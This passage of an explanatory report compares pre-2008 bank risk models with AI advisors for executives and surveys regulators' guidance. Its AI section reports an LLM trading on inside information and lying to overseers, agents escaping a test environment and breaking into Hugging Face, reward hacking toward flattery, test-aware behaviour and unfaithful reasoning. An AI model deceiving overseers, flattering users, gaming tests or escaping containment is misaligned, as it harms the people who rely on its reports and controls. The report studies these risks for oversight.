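
This approach could underrate the risk of an AI advisor, because a person makes the final decision. The risk models of 2007 could not trade either, and banks still lost tens of billions of dollars on positions that the models had made look safe. But examiners can treat important advice more seriously. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that they may consider how serious and reversible a decision is, and that the framework sets no mandatory scoring formula.

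The OCC also warns against treating human approval as a formality. A reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and time to reject what the system proposes. Prince had the authority to stop Citigroup's super-senior strategy in 2006, but by his own account he lacked the information. The framework applies only to banks the OCC supervises, so it would not cover a hedge fund like LTCM or an insurer like AIG.

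## Did executives believe the models or use them as cover?

After the crisis, Charles Prince of Citigroup and Stanley O'Neal of Merrill Lynch both said that their firms' mortgage holdings had surprised them. Either man had reason to say this whether he had trusted the models or used them as cover, so their testimony can't settle the question. Better evidence comes from what bankers did with their own money before the crisis, and from what they did when a model produced a result they disliked.

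### What each explanation predicts

| | If bankers believed the models | If they used the models as cover |
|---|---|---|
| Their own money | They leave it in houses and bank shares | They sell early or hedge |
| An unwelcome result from a model | They cut the position | They change or override the model |
| After the losses | They are surprised and blame the model | They claim to be surprised and blame the model |

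The last row barely helps distinguish executives who believed the models from those who used them as cover, because both groups give the same account afterward. The other two rows are more promising, although they test beliefs about housing and banks more directly than beliefs about any particular model.

Both explanations can be true of the same bank. A trader may favor a model because it raises his bonus, while his chief executive sincerely trusts the resulting figure. Both can also be true of one person. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) discusses theories in which wishful thinking spreads through the financial industry during a boom. A banker affected in this way would sincerely believe his model but would not have welcomed a better one.

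### Why quants kept a model they disliked

Quants in banks' derivatives departments are the clearest case of people using a model without believing it. MacKenzie and Spears conducted 29 interviews with quants, only eight of them before the crisis. In five of those eight, the quant gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula. Four of the five criticized it, including two who had made important contributions to it. The most junior, who worked for a hedge fund, came closest to defending it, but he was already experimenting with an alternative that allowed for more extreme events.

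Five people are a tiny sample, and the market turmoil of May 2005 may have influenced their views. But they spoke before the mortgage crisis, so they were not making excuses for it.

They kept the model largely because of how banks record profit. Suppose a bank sells a ten-year contract for $100 million, and its model values the contract at $95 million. The bank can book the expected $5 million profit on the first day, or book $500,000 a year for ten years. If the trader's bonus is 10 percent of booked profit, he gets $500,000 this year under the first method and $50,000 a year under the second. If he left after three years, he would collect only $150,000 under the second method.

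Traders wanted first-day profit, but auditors became stricter about it after 2001. The energy company Enron had indiscriminately booked expected profits from its contracts before it went bankrupt, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed the next year. The surviving auditors wanted banks to value contracts with observable inputs and to show evidence that later price changes would not wipe out the profit.

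Nobody can directly observe how likely two companies are to default together. In the late 1990s, banks often used the correlation between the companies' share prices as a substitute, which was easy to challenge. Once standard CDO tranches began trading, banks could use the Gaussian copula to infer a correlation from tranche prices. In practice, auditors treated this figure as an observation, partly because the copula was the market standard. A bank that wanted to book profit with the copula therefore also used it to produce the evidence its auditors required.

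Hedging also gave traders a reason to use the standard copula. A profit was reasonably certain only if the bank had hedged the trade, and risk controllers almost always used that model to decide whether it had. A trader with a better model would have chosen different hedges, which the controllers would probably have considered mistakes. He could then have lost both his first-day profit and his permission to trade.

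Banks also compared their valuations every month through Totem, a service run by the data company Markit. Totem sent each trading desk hypothetical CDOs to price, then showed it the other desks' anonymous answers unless its own prices were too far from the average. One quant said that the finance department was pleased as long as Totem showed "a happy result," meaning prices close to everyone else's. But Totem measured only agreement, so if every bank had overvalued a CDO by 10 percent, they would all have passed.

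The pressure to conform even affected J.P. Morgan, which had developed the version of the copula that became standard. The bank did not use it to value its own trades until about a year later, when everyone else had adopted it. At the one bank where MacKenzie and Spears found a radically different model, the finance department still looked at the standard correlations for reference.

One quant called the copula "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss). He said that traders at a bank without such a device would leave for its competitors. The copula served as strategic cover, because traders wanted the profit for their bonuses and the bank needed an acceptable reason to book it. This required little deceit, since the quants, auditors and risk controllers all knew which model they were using.

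An executive further from the desk saw traders, auditors, risk controllers and rival banks agree on a value, and could easily have taken this as four independent opinions when all of them had used the same model.

These quants mostly worked on corporate debt, which did not cause the largest losses. Their interviews show how a bank can depend on a model that its own experts distrust, but reveal little about the people who ran mortgage businesses.

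### Risk figures as a display of control

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that organizations were increasingly concerned with protecting their reputations. He thought they favored procedures they could defend after something went wrong, even if those procedures did little to reduce the original danger. On this view, a daily VaR report helps a bank's management even if nobody believes the number, because it shows supervisors and shareholders that the bank has a system for controlling risk.

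Anette Mikes found that banks' risk departments differed in how much they trusted measurement. For *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (2011), she studied two banks in detail and conducted 53 interviews at five others. Some departments were enthusiastic about measurement and tried to extend it to more of the business. Others were skeptical and gave senior managers scenarios and expert opinions about emerging dangers. Regulators required banks to calculate risk figures, but Mikes's comparison suggests that managers still chose how much to rely on them.

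### What mortgage managers did with their own houses

Cheng and colleagues tested whether people who worked with mortgage securities had expected the housing market to crash. They selected 400 mid-level managers from the public registration list for an American securitization conference in early 2006. For comparison, they chose 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialize in real estate. They used public records to find when each person had bought and sold homes.

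The analysts are the more useful comparison because they worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, but had no special knowledge of mortgages. The table below averages the yearly rates for 2004 to 2006.

| Group | Homes sold without a replacement, per 100 homeowners a year | Second homes and moves to a more expensive home, per 100 homeowners a year |
|---|---|---|
| Securitization managers | 3.1 | 9.7 |
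| Stock analysts | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| Lawyers | 3.8 | 6.6 |

The managers sold slightly fewer homes than the other groups and bought more, the opposite of what we would expect if they had foreseen a crash. The gap in purchases was widest in 2005, when the managers made 12.1 purchases per 100 homeowners and the analysts made 7.0. Most of the other yearly differences were small enough to have arisen by chance, so the study gives stronger evidence that the managers were not cautious than that they were unusually optimistic.

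The managers' typical mortgage stayed at about 80 percent of the purchase price throughout, much like the analysts', which suggests that they weren't buying homes while leaving the risk of a crash to their lenders. They sold somewhat more homes than the analysts in 2007 and 2008, but the difference came mainly from people who had lost their jobs.

Their trades also turned out badly. Cheng and colleagues compared each person's results from 2000 to 2010 with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they owned at the start. On this measure, the managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. Managers at firms that issued mortgage securities did 6 points worse than those at firms that invested in them. If the managers at issuing firms had known the market would crash, they should have done better than their customers.

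However, a manager could have known that subprime loans were bad, still believed that house prices in general would hold up, and sold mortgage securities without expecting a disaster. Lawsuits later uncovered emails in which people who worked on CDOs called mortgage securities garbage, but Cheng and colleagues note that such emails rarely came from top executives. The records also don't show whether any of the managers protected themselves in other ways, such as by betting against homebuilders' shares.

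### Chief executives' shares and what they had already cashed out

A chief executive's large holding of his own bank's shares provides a similar test of whether he believed the models. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) examined 95 large American banks and found that, at the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in his bank worth more than eight times his pay for that year.

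Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that more than three-quarters of the chief executives they studied reported selling no shares as prices collapsed. By the end of 2008, the chief executives' average loss on their shares was $31.5 million, and the median loss was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also searched the records that executives must file when they hedge their shares, and found no hedges.

They then checked whether banks did better when their chief executives had more to lose. A one-standard-deviation increase in the dollar value of a chief executive's incentives was associated with a share return about 10 percentage points lower during the crisis. If executives had knowingly gambled with other people's money, one would expect the opposite, because those with the least at stake should have made the worst gambles.

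Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) object in *The Wages of Failure* that counting executives' losses on shares ignores the money they had already taken home. They added up what the top five executives at each of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers received from 2000 to 2008, in January 2009 dollars.

| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the five executives' holdings at the start of 2000 | About $800 million | About $600 million |
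| Cash bonuses, 2000–08 | More than $300 million | More than $150 million |
| Sales of shares and options, 2000–08 | About $1.1 billion | About $850 million |
| Total cashed out | About $1.4 billion | About $1 billion |

The Bear Stearns team cashed out about $600 million more than its holdings had been worth in 2000, and the Lehman team about $400 million more. Shareholders who held their shares throughout the period lost most of their money. The executives also took losses. James Cayne, the chairman of Bear Stearns, received $61 million for shares that had been worth $963 million at their peak.

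The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that executives who kept so many shares did not foresee the collapse. They argue that bonuses for short-term results, which nobody had to repay, gave executives a reason to tolerate a higher chance of disaster at some unknown date. Even an executive who thought a disaster very unlikely would have had that reason. Regular share sales are weak evidence of bad faith, because any financial adviser would tell someone with most of his wealth in one company's shares to sell some of them.

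The money executives had already earned may have affected how hard they looked for problems. To check whether a super-senior tranche was safe, an executive might have had to argue with a profitable desk and risk losing business to rivals. He had less reason to do this if he would be rich whatever happened. He could sincerely believe the model partly because he would lose less than his shareholders if it was wrong.

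Holding on to shares doesn't prove faith in a risk model either. A chief executive might trust his own judgment more than any model, or avoid selling because it would alarm investors. Both studies provide strong evidence that most bank leaders did not expect ruin, but they don't show why those leaders felt safe.

### When an honest estimate cost money

Banks had a direct financial reason to prefer low risk estimates, because regulators used those estimates to set capital requirements. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2016) examined banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013 to test whether those short of capital reported less risk than they were taking.

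Researchers could not observe a bank's true risk, so they counted exceptions, the days when its losses exceeded its reported VaR. A bank can have too many exceptions because its model is poor or because it has deliberately reported too little risk. But a poor model should be equally poor however much capital the bank has. If exceptions rise after capital falls, deliberate under-reporting becomes a more likely explanation.

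Begley and colleagues reported in their first draft, from 2014, that a drop of one standard deviation in a bank's equity capital led to three times as many exceptions in the next quarter. If losses follow a bell curve and a bank's VaR was accurate to begin with, the bank would have to understate it by about 19 percent to triple its exceptions.

An understatement of this size reduces a bank's capital requirement only temporarily. Suppose a bank's true ten-day VaR is $100 million and it reports $81 million. At three times VaR, its requirement falls from $300 million to $243 million. Over a full year the bank should have seven or eight exceptions, and under the Basel rules seven would normally raise the multiplier to 3.65, bringing the requirement back up to $296 million. Because the saving is temporary, under-reporting is most valuable to a bank that is running out of capital.

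Part of this pattern has an innocent explanation. A bank that has just lost money has less capital, and the turbulent markets that caused the loss may also produce more exceptions even if the bank reports its risk honestly. To address this, *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* also uses a feature of the Basel rules that abruptly changes how much a bank can expect to gain from under-reporting. The results again suggested that banks under-reported deliberately to save capital. Under-reporting was worst when the whole financial system was in danger.

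A bank can lower its reported risk through its modelling choices, without falsifying anything. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk varied systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of historical data a bank used. Banks with little capital tended to choose less conservative methods. A risk manager could defend each of these choices on technical grounds, perhaps sincerely.

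Before the crisis, UBS's VaR had apparently been too high for ordinary trading, so the bank doesn't fit this pattern. Its failure to count the super-senior tranches looks more like the result of a mistaken belief than part of a general habit of underreporting risk.

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found a similar problem with loans in Germany, where in 2007 some banks began using their own models to set capital requirements for credit risk. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), they report that the banks underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans with a predicted default rate of 1 percent would have defaulted at a rate of 1.5 to 2 percent.

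The banks also charged higher interest on loans made under the new approach, even though their models rated those loans as less risky. This is some of the best evidence against sincere belief in the models, because the same bank appeared to use one view of the risk for its regulator and another for its customers. But the evidence is about institutions, and it may not reflect what any one person believed. The person who set the interest rate may never have spoken to the person who built the capital model, and the chief executive may not have known about the difference.

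The rating agencies faced a similar temptation, since issuers paid them and wanted large AAA tranches. John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang compared the size of the AAA tranches in 916 CDOs with the size a leading agency's model would have allowed. They report in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012) that the agency often approved larger tranches than its model supported. It made the biggest upward adjustments where the model supported the smallest AAA tranches.

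Griffin and Tang examined likely reasons for an agency to depart from its model, such as a skilled manager or unusually strong legal protection for investors, but these did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Bankers who gamed the ratings still had to satisfy the model's formal requirements, whereas here the agency itself overrode the model's result. A risk controller at UBS who accepted a AAA rating may have thought he was relying on a model when he was relying on someone's decision to overrule it.

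### J.P. Morgan changes its VaR model

J.P. Morgan's switch to its flawed VaR model in January 2012 shows how belief and convenience can combine within a few days. The Chief Investment Office had built up credit derivatives that pushed the whole bank over its $125 million VaR limit. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs what happened next from internal emails.

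Risk managers asked Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, to approve a temporary increase in the limit to $140 million. They told him that the unit had developed an improved VaR model and expected to start using it by the end of the month. The new model would cut the unit's VaR by an estimated 44 percent. Dimon approved the higher limit. When the new model took effect, the unit's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the unit had not halved its positions.

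The unit's staff thought the old model overstated the risk, which was a respectable argument for the change. But they pressed for a model that lowered the unit's VaR while the unit was breaching its limits, and that timing is hard to dismiss as a coincidence. If they had trusted VaR as a measure of danger, they would have first asked whether the unit's positions were too large.

Dimon's behavior looks more like trust. In April he publicly called the growing concern about the trades "a complete tempest in a teapot," which would have been a foolish thing to say if he had known what was coming. Cheng and colleagues cite the affair as an example of a chief executive learning relatively late about a position his traders had built up. In May the bank went back to the old model and revised the unit's average first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million.

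Still, Dimon had enough information in January to ask what the unit held and how much it could lose. He learned from the request for a higher limit that the limit was a problem and that a new model would soon make the problem disappear.

### Being wrong in company

An executive can also follow a model because his rivals do. In 1931 John Maynard Keynes wrote that a "sound" banker is one who is "ruined in a conventional and orthodox way along with his fellows," so that nobody can really blame him, rather than one who foresees danger and avoids it.

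Joining a booming business can be a rational choice even for a chief executive who knows the danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 5 percent chance of a crisis each year. An executive who stays out has a 20 percent chance of being fired in a normal year, because his profits lag behind his rivals', and no chance in a crisis. One who joins in has a 2 percent chance in a normal year and a 60 percent chance in a crisis. Overall, staying out gives him a 19 percent chance of losing his job each year, and joining in about 5 percent. He might therefore join in without being deceived by any model.

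Fahlenbrach and Stulz themselves suggest that chief executives may have expanded in subprime securities because they feared investors would punish a bank that wasn't growing. An executive with this fear might keep all his shares and suffer a large loss, so their evidence on shareholdings can't rule out herding.

Charles Prince gave the best-known description of the pressure in July 2007, when he told the *Financial Times* that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance." He was talking about loans for corporate buyouts, and he expected trouble when cheap money ran out. The remark shows that he could see a danger in that business and still feel unable to leave before his competitors. It does not show whether he doubted the super-senior tranches, though people often quote it as proof that he knew the mortgage market was about to collapse.

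Shared models made it easier to do what other banks were doing. In 2004 J.P. Morgan tried to persuade other banks to quote CDO prices with a very simple version of the copula. One person involved told MacKenzie and Spears that if everyone agreed on the model, "it didn't matter whether it was a good model or not." He was right about quoting prices, because two traders need only a shared convention to make a deal. The same attitude is dangerous in risk management, where a shared error exposes every bank to the same loss.

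The leaders of 2007 had less protection than Keynes's banker, who escaped blame because his peers had failed in the same way. Prince, O'Neal and Marcel Ospel of UBS all lost their jobs, even though their banks had made much the same mistake. The shared mistake helped them more in answering accusations of negligence than in keeping their jobs.

### Traders, quants, executives and directors

The evidence that people used models because they were convenient is strongest for traders and the people who arranged CDOs. Their bonuses depended on profits that a model allowed them to book, and some searched for ways to exploit the ratings. But the mortgage managers' home purchases suggest that many expected the boom to last, or at least did not expect house prices to fall everywhere. A trader could manipulate a risk estimate because he thought the real risk was too small to matter.

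Many quants used models whose weaknesses they understood. They had limited power to change models, since a different one would have caused trouble with auditors and risk controllers. Their private doubts rarely reached senior executives in a useful form. A chief executive who heard that the copula lacked a proper theory of hedging would not have known from this to sell mortgage securities.

Most chief executives probably believed that their banks were safe. They kept so much of their own wealth in their banks' shares that deliberate deception is not the best general explanation. However, this belief was convenient, and many did little to test it. Lehman's executives are an exception to simple deference, because they raised risk limits that constrained them. They may have trusted their own judgment, but they clearly did not feel bound by the firm's risk measures.

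There is much less evidence about directors. None of these studies covered directors' own investments or their private opinions of the models. Outside directors earned little from any particular trade, so they had less reason than traders to want a low risk estimate. But they benefited from being able to show that the bank had a system for monitoring risk.

Citigroup shareholders sued the bank's directors, accusing them of ignoring warning signs about subprime mortgages. In February 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed most of the claims, noting that the shareholders did not dispute that the bank had procedures for monitoring risk. He held that directors were not personally liable just because they had failed to predict the extent of a business risk. The procedures therefore helped the directors in court despite failing to protect the bank, and would have done so whether or not the directors believed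 the risk figures.

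## How an AI advisor differs from a financial risk model

Quants had written down the methods behind the risk figures that bank directors received in 2007. An executive who consults an AI advisor usually gets a written argument from a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce answers piece by piece. Training sets the model's billions of numerical weights, and nobody writes out the steps that lead from a question to a recommendation.

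| Property | Risk model | AI advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Defined in advance | Almost anything the executive asks |
| Output | A number | A recommendation with arguments |
| Checking | An outsider with the data can redo the calculation | Nobody can derive the answer from a written specification |
| Effect of the person asking | None | Wording and apparent wishes can change the answer |
| Aims | None, though people around the model had them | The system may act toward ends its user did not set |
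| Explanation | The formula and its inputs | Replies to follow-up questions, which may be inaccurate |

### Broad questions and few tests

Gary Gorton's model for AIG estimated losses from defaults, but collateral calls did much more to drain the company's cash. An executive with an AI advisor could have asked how the credit default swaps might leave AIG short of cash. A competent answer would have covered falling prices, a downgrade of AIG and the bonds it had lent out. An AI advisor can therefore help with dangers that the firm's models do not measure.

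This breadth makes the advice harder to test. A bank can compare about 250 daily value-at-risk (VaR) estimates a year with actual results. By contrast, Merrill Lynch made a single decision in 2006 to compete with Citigroup for CDO business, and the cost took about a year to become clear. An advisor that guessed at random on ten yes-or-no questions would still get at least six right 38 percent of the time.

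The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators internationally. Its consultation draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that there may be no verified right answer against which to judge an LLM's output, so firms may need experts to evaluate it. But experts can make the same mistake as the AI advisor. In 2006, many would have approved a memo that called super-senior tranches safe.

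### Redoing the calculation

J.P. Morgan's inquiry into its 2012 trading loss found the faulty VaR formula because it was in a spreadsheet. An LLM has no single line that an investigator could read and correct. In one of the FSB's examples, an insurer uses an LLM to help process claims, although the vendor admits it does not fully understand how the model produces its output.

A firm can often reproduce an AI advisor's answer by asking the same model the same question with the same settings, but this repeats the calculation without checking it. The firm may no longer be able to reproduce the answer if its provider replaces the model, which the FSB warns can happen without adequate notice.

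One test in the FSB draft submits the same question several times, hours or days apart. This exposes erratic advice but not an error the advisor repeats every time. Banks' monthly comparison of CDO prices had the same weakness.

The advantage of a written formula is also easy to exaggerate, since J.P. Morgan's own reviewers had missed the spreadsheet error.

### How the answer depends on who asks

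VaR was the same whether Charles Prince or a junior trader requested it. To get a lower figure, someone had to change the positions, the data or the model. When J.P. Morgan's Chief Investment Office changed its model, the change required a formal review and left behind emails that Senate investigators later examined.

An executive can get a different answer from an LLM by rewording the question. The FSB notes that even small changes in wording can significantly alter the output. If Stanley O'Neal had been able to ask an LLM in 2006 how Merrill could become the leading CDO arranger, it might have given him a plan for growth. He would have been more likely to get doubts about the whole business if he had asked why Citigroup was keeping tranches that earned almost nothing.

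An AI advisor can be sycophantic even when the question is neutral, if earlier messages reveal what the executive hopes to hear. If the firm doesn't record these exchanges, its directors may see the favorable memo but not the versions the executive discarded.

### Ends the user did not set

The largest difference is that an AI system can choose actions according to how well they serve a goal, and that goal may differ from the one its user stated. VaR and the Gaussian copula were passive formulas with no goals. Traders wanted bonuses and CDO arrangers wanted AAA ratings, so they looked for inputs that would make the formulas produce the results they wanted.

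Training can create a difference between an AI advisor and a financial risk model. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a system's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If a developer trains an advisor on executives' ratings of its memos, and executives give higher ratings to memos that endorse their plans, training will favor endorsement even though nobody asked for it. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a system finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the intended task.

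*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) describes an experiment in which Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn told an LLM to obey securities law and maximize profits, then gave it private information. The model traded on the information and lied to its human overseers. Because the experimenters set the profit goal, this is better evidence that an LLM may use forbidden methods than that it may form its own goals. But the lie is relevant to executives because they learn about most of their firm's trades from reports.

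A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI tested its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks with some of the usual safeguards switched off. AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. No human directed the attack. Danielsson's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), attribute the attack to an attempt to obtain the test's answers.

Some AI systems also behave differently when a situation looks like a test, whereas a VaR formula works the same way in a backtest as in daily use. In 2025 OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research tried to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. They report in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that the training cut the covert action rate of OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in their tests.

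However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that the more aware the models were of this, the less often they acted covertly. The 0.4 percent figure may therefore understate how often the model would act covertly in ordinary use.

This evidence is only indirectly relevant to advice for executives. The researchers designed their scenarios to provoke misconduct, and developers have since released newer models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had tools that an advisor limited to writing memos wouldn't have. None of this work measured whether an AI system slants strategic advice toward its own goals. But the evidence does show that executives can't assume, as they could with VaR, that only people will try to get around the rules.

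Executives have always taken advice from people with their own aims, including the CDO desks at UBS and Merrill. But a bank can withhold a trader's bonus, and a court can send him to prison. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that such incentives don't work on an algorithm that responds only to its objective. Regulators then have to control a firm that is itself trying to control its AI.

### Asking the advisor for its reasons

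Executives could use a historical simulation to identify the past day that produced a loss, but not to discuss whether that day was relevant. They can ask an AI advisor what would have to happen for a AAA tranche to lose 40 percent of its value, and then challenge the answer. They can also ask basic questions without revealing their ignorance to the traders who work for them.

The advisor's account of its own reasoning is less dependable. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favored one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's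 R1 in 39 percent.

An executive's own opinion could act as the same sort of hint. The advisor might agree with him because he had stated his view, then justify its answer without mentioning his influence. CDO investors faced a similar problem. Griffin and Tang found that a leading rating agency often approved larger AAA tranches than its model supported, so an investor who studied only the model would have misunderstood the rating.

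An AI advisor's argument can be sound even if it doesn't describe how the advisor reached its answer. Sihan Shu objected that CDOs added little diversification, for example, and anyone could have checked that claim against the loan data, whether a person or an AI had made it. Executives are therefore safer asking an AI advisor for evidence their staff can verify than for an account of its reasoning.

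### Finding a buried exposure

An AI advisor might have helped most by putting together information that a bank already had. Citigroup's super-senior exposure, for example, was spread over dozens of deals. An LLM with access to the contracts could have listed what the bank owned and what it had promised to buy, without leaving out positions because they were rated AAA.

AIG needed a similar search, since its top executives said they did not know the collateral terms until counterparties began demanding cash. An LLM could have extracted the terms from each contract, and estimating the cash AIG might owe would then have taken only simple arithmetic.

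The FSB describes a medium-sized regional bank that uses AI to prepare small-business loan proposals. The system cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes, and it matched human reviewers at spotting inconsistent data and possible fraud in every test case. It was more than 80 percent accurate at extracting financial data. If it were exactly 80 percent accurate and its errors were independent, it would extract ten figures without a mistake only about 11 percent of the time. Staff would have to check an AI-generated list of AIG's collateral terms against the contracts, but that is easier than compiling the list themselves.

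According to the same FSB draft, another bank's machine-learning system identified more than 95 percent of the business loans that went bad in 2022, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble repaying. The case study does not give the number of false alarms, so the 95 percent figure alone does not show how well the system distinguished bad loans from good ones. Still, early warning gave the bank time to restructure debts, whereas Merrill had no such time left when its board first heard about its CDOs.

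A search cannot recover information that the firm never collected. UBS's systems lacked important details about the mortgages behind its securities, and LTCM's lenders had no access to the fund's full portfolio.

An AI advisor could also argue against a plan with no career at stake, unlike Madelyn Antoncic at Lehman. A board could require an AI-written memo arguing against every very large position. But an executive can ignore a memo more easily than a senior colleague, so the memo alone would not be effective challenge.

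### Danielsson and his co-authors on AI and crises

Jon Danielsson was one of seven academics and practitioners who warned the Basel Committee in 2001 that shared risk models could make banks sell together. His work with Andreas Uthemann applies the idea to AI, using a model in which investors decide whether to stay in a market or withdraw.

Suppose staying costs an investor *c* and pays *b* if there is no crisis, while withdrawing pays nothing. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who withdraw exceeds θ, the largest share the system can survive. An investor at the tipping point thinks every share of withdrawals is equally likely, and so puts the chance of avoiding a crisis at θ. Staying is then worth *b*θ − *c* on average, which is zero when θ = *c/b*.

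Danielsson and Uthemann then assume that AI systems always succeed when they try to withdraw, while people succeed only with probability *p*. If AI systems make up a share μ of investors, the tipping point becomes

θ* = (*c/b*) × [(1 − μ) × *p* + μ]

The table below uses invented values of 0.4 for *c/b* and 0.5 for *p*.

| Share of investors that are AI systems | A crisis occurs if the system cannot survive withdrawals by |
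|---|---|
| 0% | 20% of investors |
| 50% | 30% of investors |
| 100% | 40% of investors |

A financial system that could survive withdrawals by 25 percent of investors would hold if all the investors were human, but fail if half were AI systems. This result depends on AI systems withdrawing more successfully than humans, which Danielsson and Uthemann assume rather than measure. It also applies better to AI systems that move money themselves than to an advisor whose user must approve each step.

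Acting early can limit losses. When Archegos defaulted in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved first and lost little, according to Danielsson's slides, while Nomura lost $2.87 billion.

Danielsson and Uthemann's argument about trust applies more directly to executives. A firm lets an AI system handle routine tasks, sees it perform well and gives it more important decisions. Then a crisis presents a problem unlike anything in the system's training data. They call this a form of wrong-way risk, because the system is least reliable when the decision matters most. UBS's VaR model inspired similar confidence during its long run without exceptions before the crisis.

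Danielsson estimates that financial institutions pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the remaining day. An AI advisor's excellent record over the 999 days is weak evidence of how it would perform on that one day.

He also expects firms and regulators to rely on the same few AI models, which would leave them with the same blind spots. People might then treat agreement between institutions as evidence that the institutions were right, as bank executives could when everyone valued CDOs with the same copula model.

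Simulations cast some doubt on whether LLMs would give firms similar advice. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs with Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error. The Q-learning algorithms coordinated closely but were prone to behavior resembling bank runs. The LLMs were less prone to such runs, but their behavior was varied and unpredictable. Firms that use LLMs may therefore be less likely to make the same mistake at once than Danielsson fears, though each would find its own advisor harder to predict.

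Shared models can still create a common point of failure. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) examines many agents that depend on one underlying model. In its mathematical analysis, separating the agents helps contain a failure, but some systemic risk remains unless firms prevent the failure or remove the shared dependence.

Danielsson and Uthemann accept that AI can also steady markets by absorbing small shocks. They want financial authorities to build their own AI systems, keep a register of AI in firms' critical functions and set up emergency lending that starts automatically. In *AI and stability*, Danielsson also describes the opposing view that AI is only the latest in a long line of innovations and poses no new kind of threat to stability.

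### What regulators say

Official bodies have taken a middle position between these views. In 2024 the FSB found that existing rules addressed many of the dangers of AI, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence*. The FSB also warned that AI systems could harm financial stability if firms did not keep them within legal and ethical limits.

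AI agents have since made regulators more concerned. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 52 percent of financial-sector respondents reported using agents, though more than half of these were still running pilots. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, called for rules designed for AI. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports that she said relying on a person to oversee every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic.

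In November the Bank of England warned that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify market volatility and shortages of cash. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) says the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had examined what might happen when many AI agents respond to similar information. This is close to Danielsson's concern about firms acting together.

The FSB published its final guidance in October 2026. In it, the FSB asks firms to decide in advance when an AI agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also recognizes that not adopting AI has risks, including a weaker ability to detect cyberattacks, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

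In its June draft, the FSB suggested adapting personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees." It dropped this advice from the final version and warned instead that agents "do not reason like humans and may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways."

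## Experiments on how far people follow AI advice

Rules that require a person to approve an AI system's proposals help only if that person sometimes rejects them. Researchers have tested mostly students, online volunteers and doctors to see how readily people follow AI advice. There is much less evidence about managers and almost none about boards.

### Weight on advice

In the standard experiment, a person makes an estimate, receives advice and then makes a final estimate. The weight on advice is how far the person moved, as a share of the distance to the advice:

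weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a finance director forecasts sales of $100 million, an AI advisor forecasts $140 million, and she settles on $130 million. Her weight on advice is 30/40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

A high weight is not necessarily a mistake, because the right weight depends on whether her forecasts or the advice are more accurate on average. One result could be luck. The advice will have reduced her error from $38 million to $8 million if sales turn out to be $138 million, but raised it from $5 million to $25 million if they turn out to be $105 million.

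Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model a person who weights each source by how precise she thinks it is. If a director believes the AI's errors have half the standard deviation of her own, she gives it a weight of 0.8. Suppose the two are in fact equally accurate, with independent errors and a standard deviation of $10 million each. The best weight is then 0.5, which reduces the standard deviation of her error to $7.1 million. With a weight of 0.8, it is $8.2 million, so she trusts the AI too much but still does better than she would alone. She gains nothing if both make the same error, for example because both relied on the same credit rating.

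Following unchecked advice is also a fault when the advice happens to be right, because she would have followed bad advice just as far.

For questions with a right and a wrong answer, researchers measure how often people who are wrong switch to correct advice and how often people who are right resist incorrect advice. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100 percent on the first measure and zero on the second.

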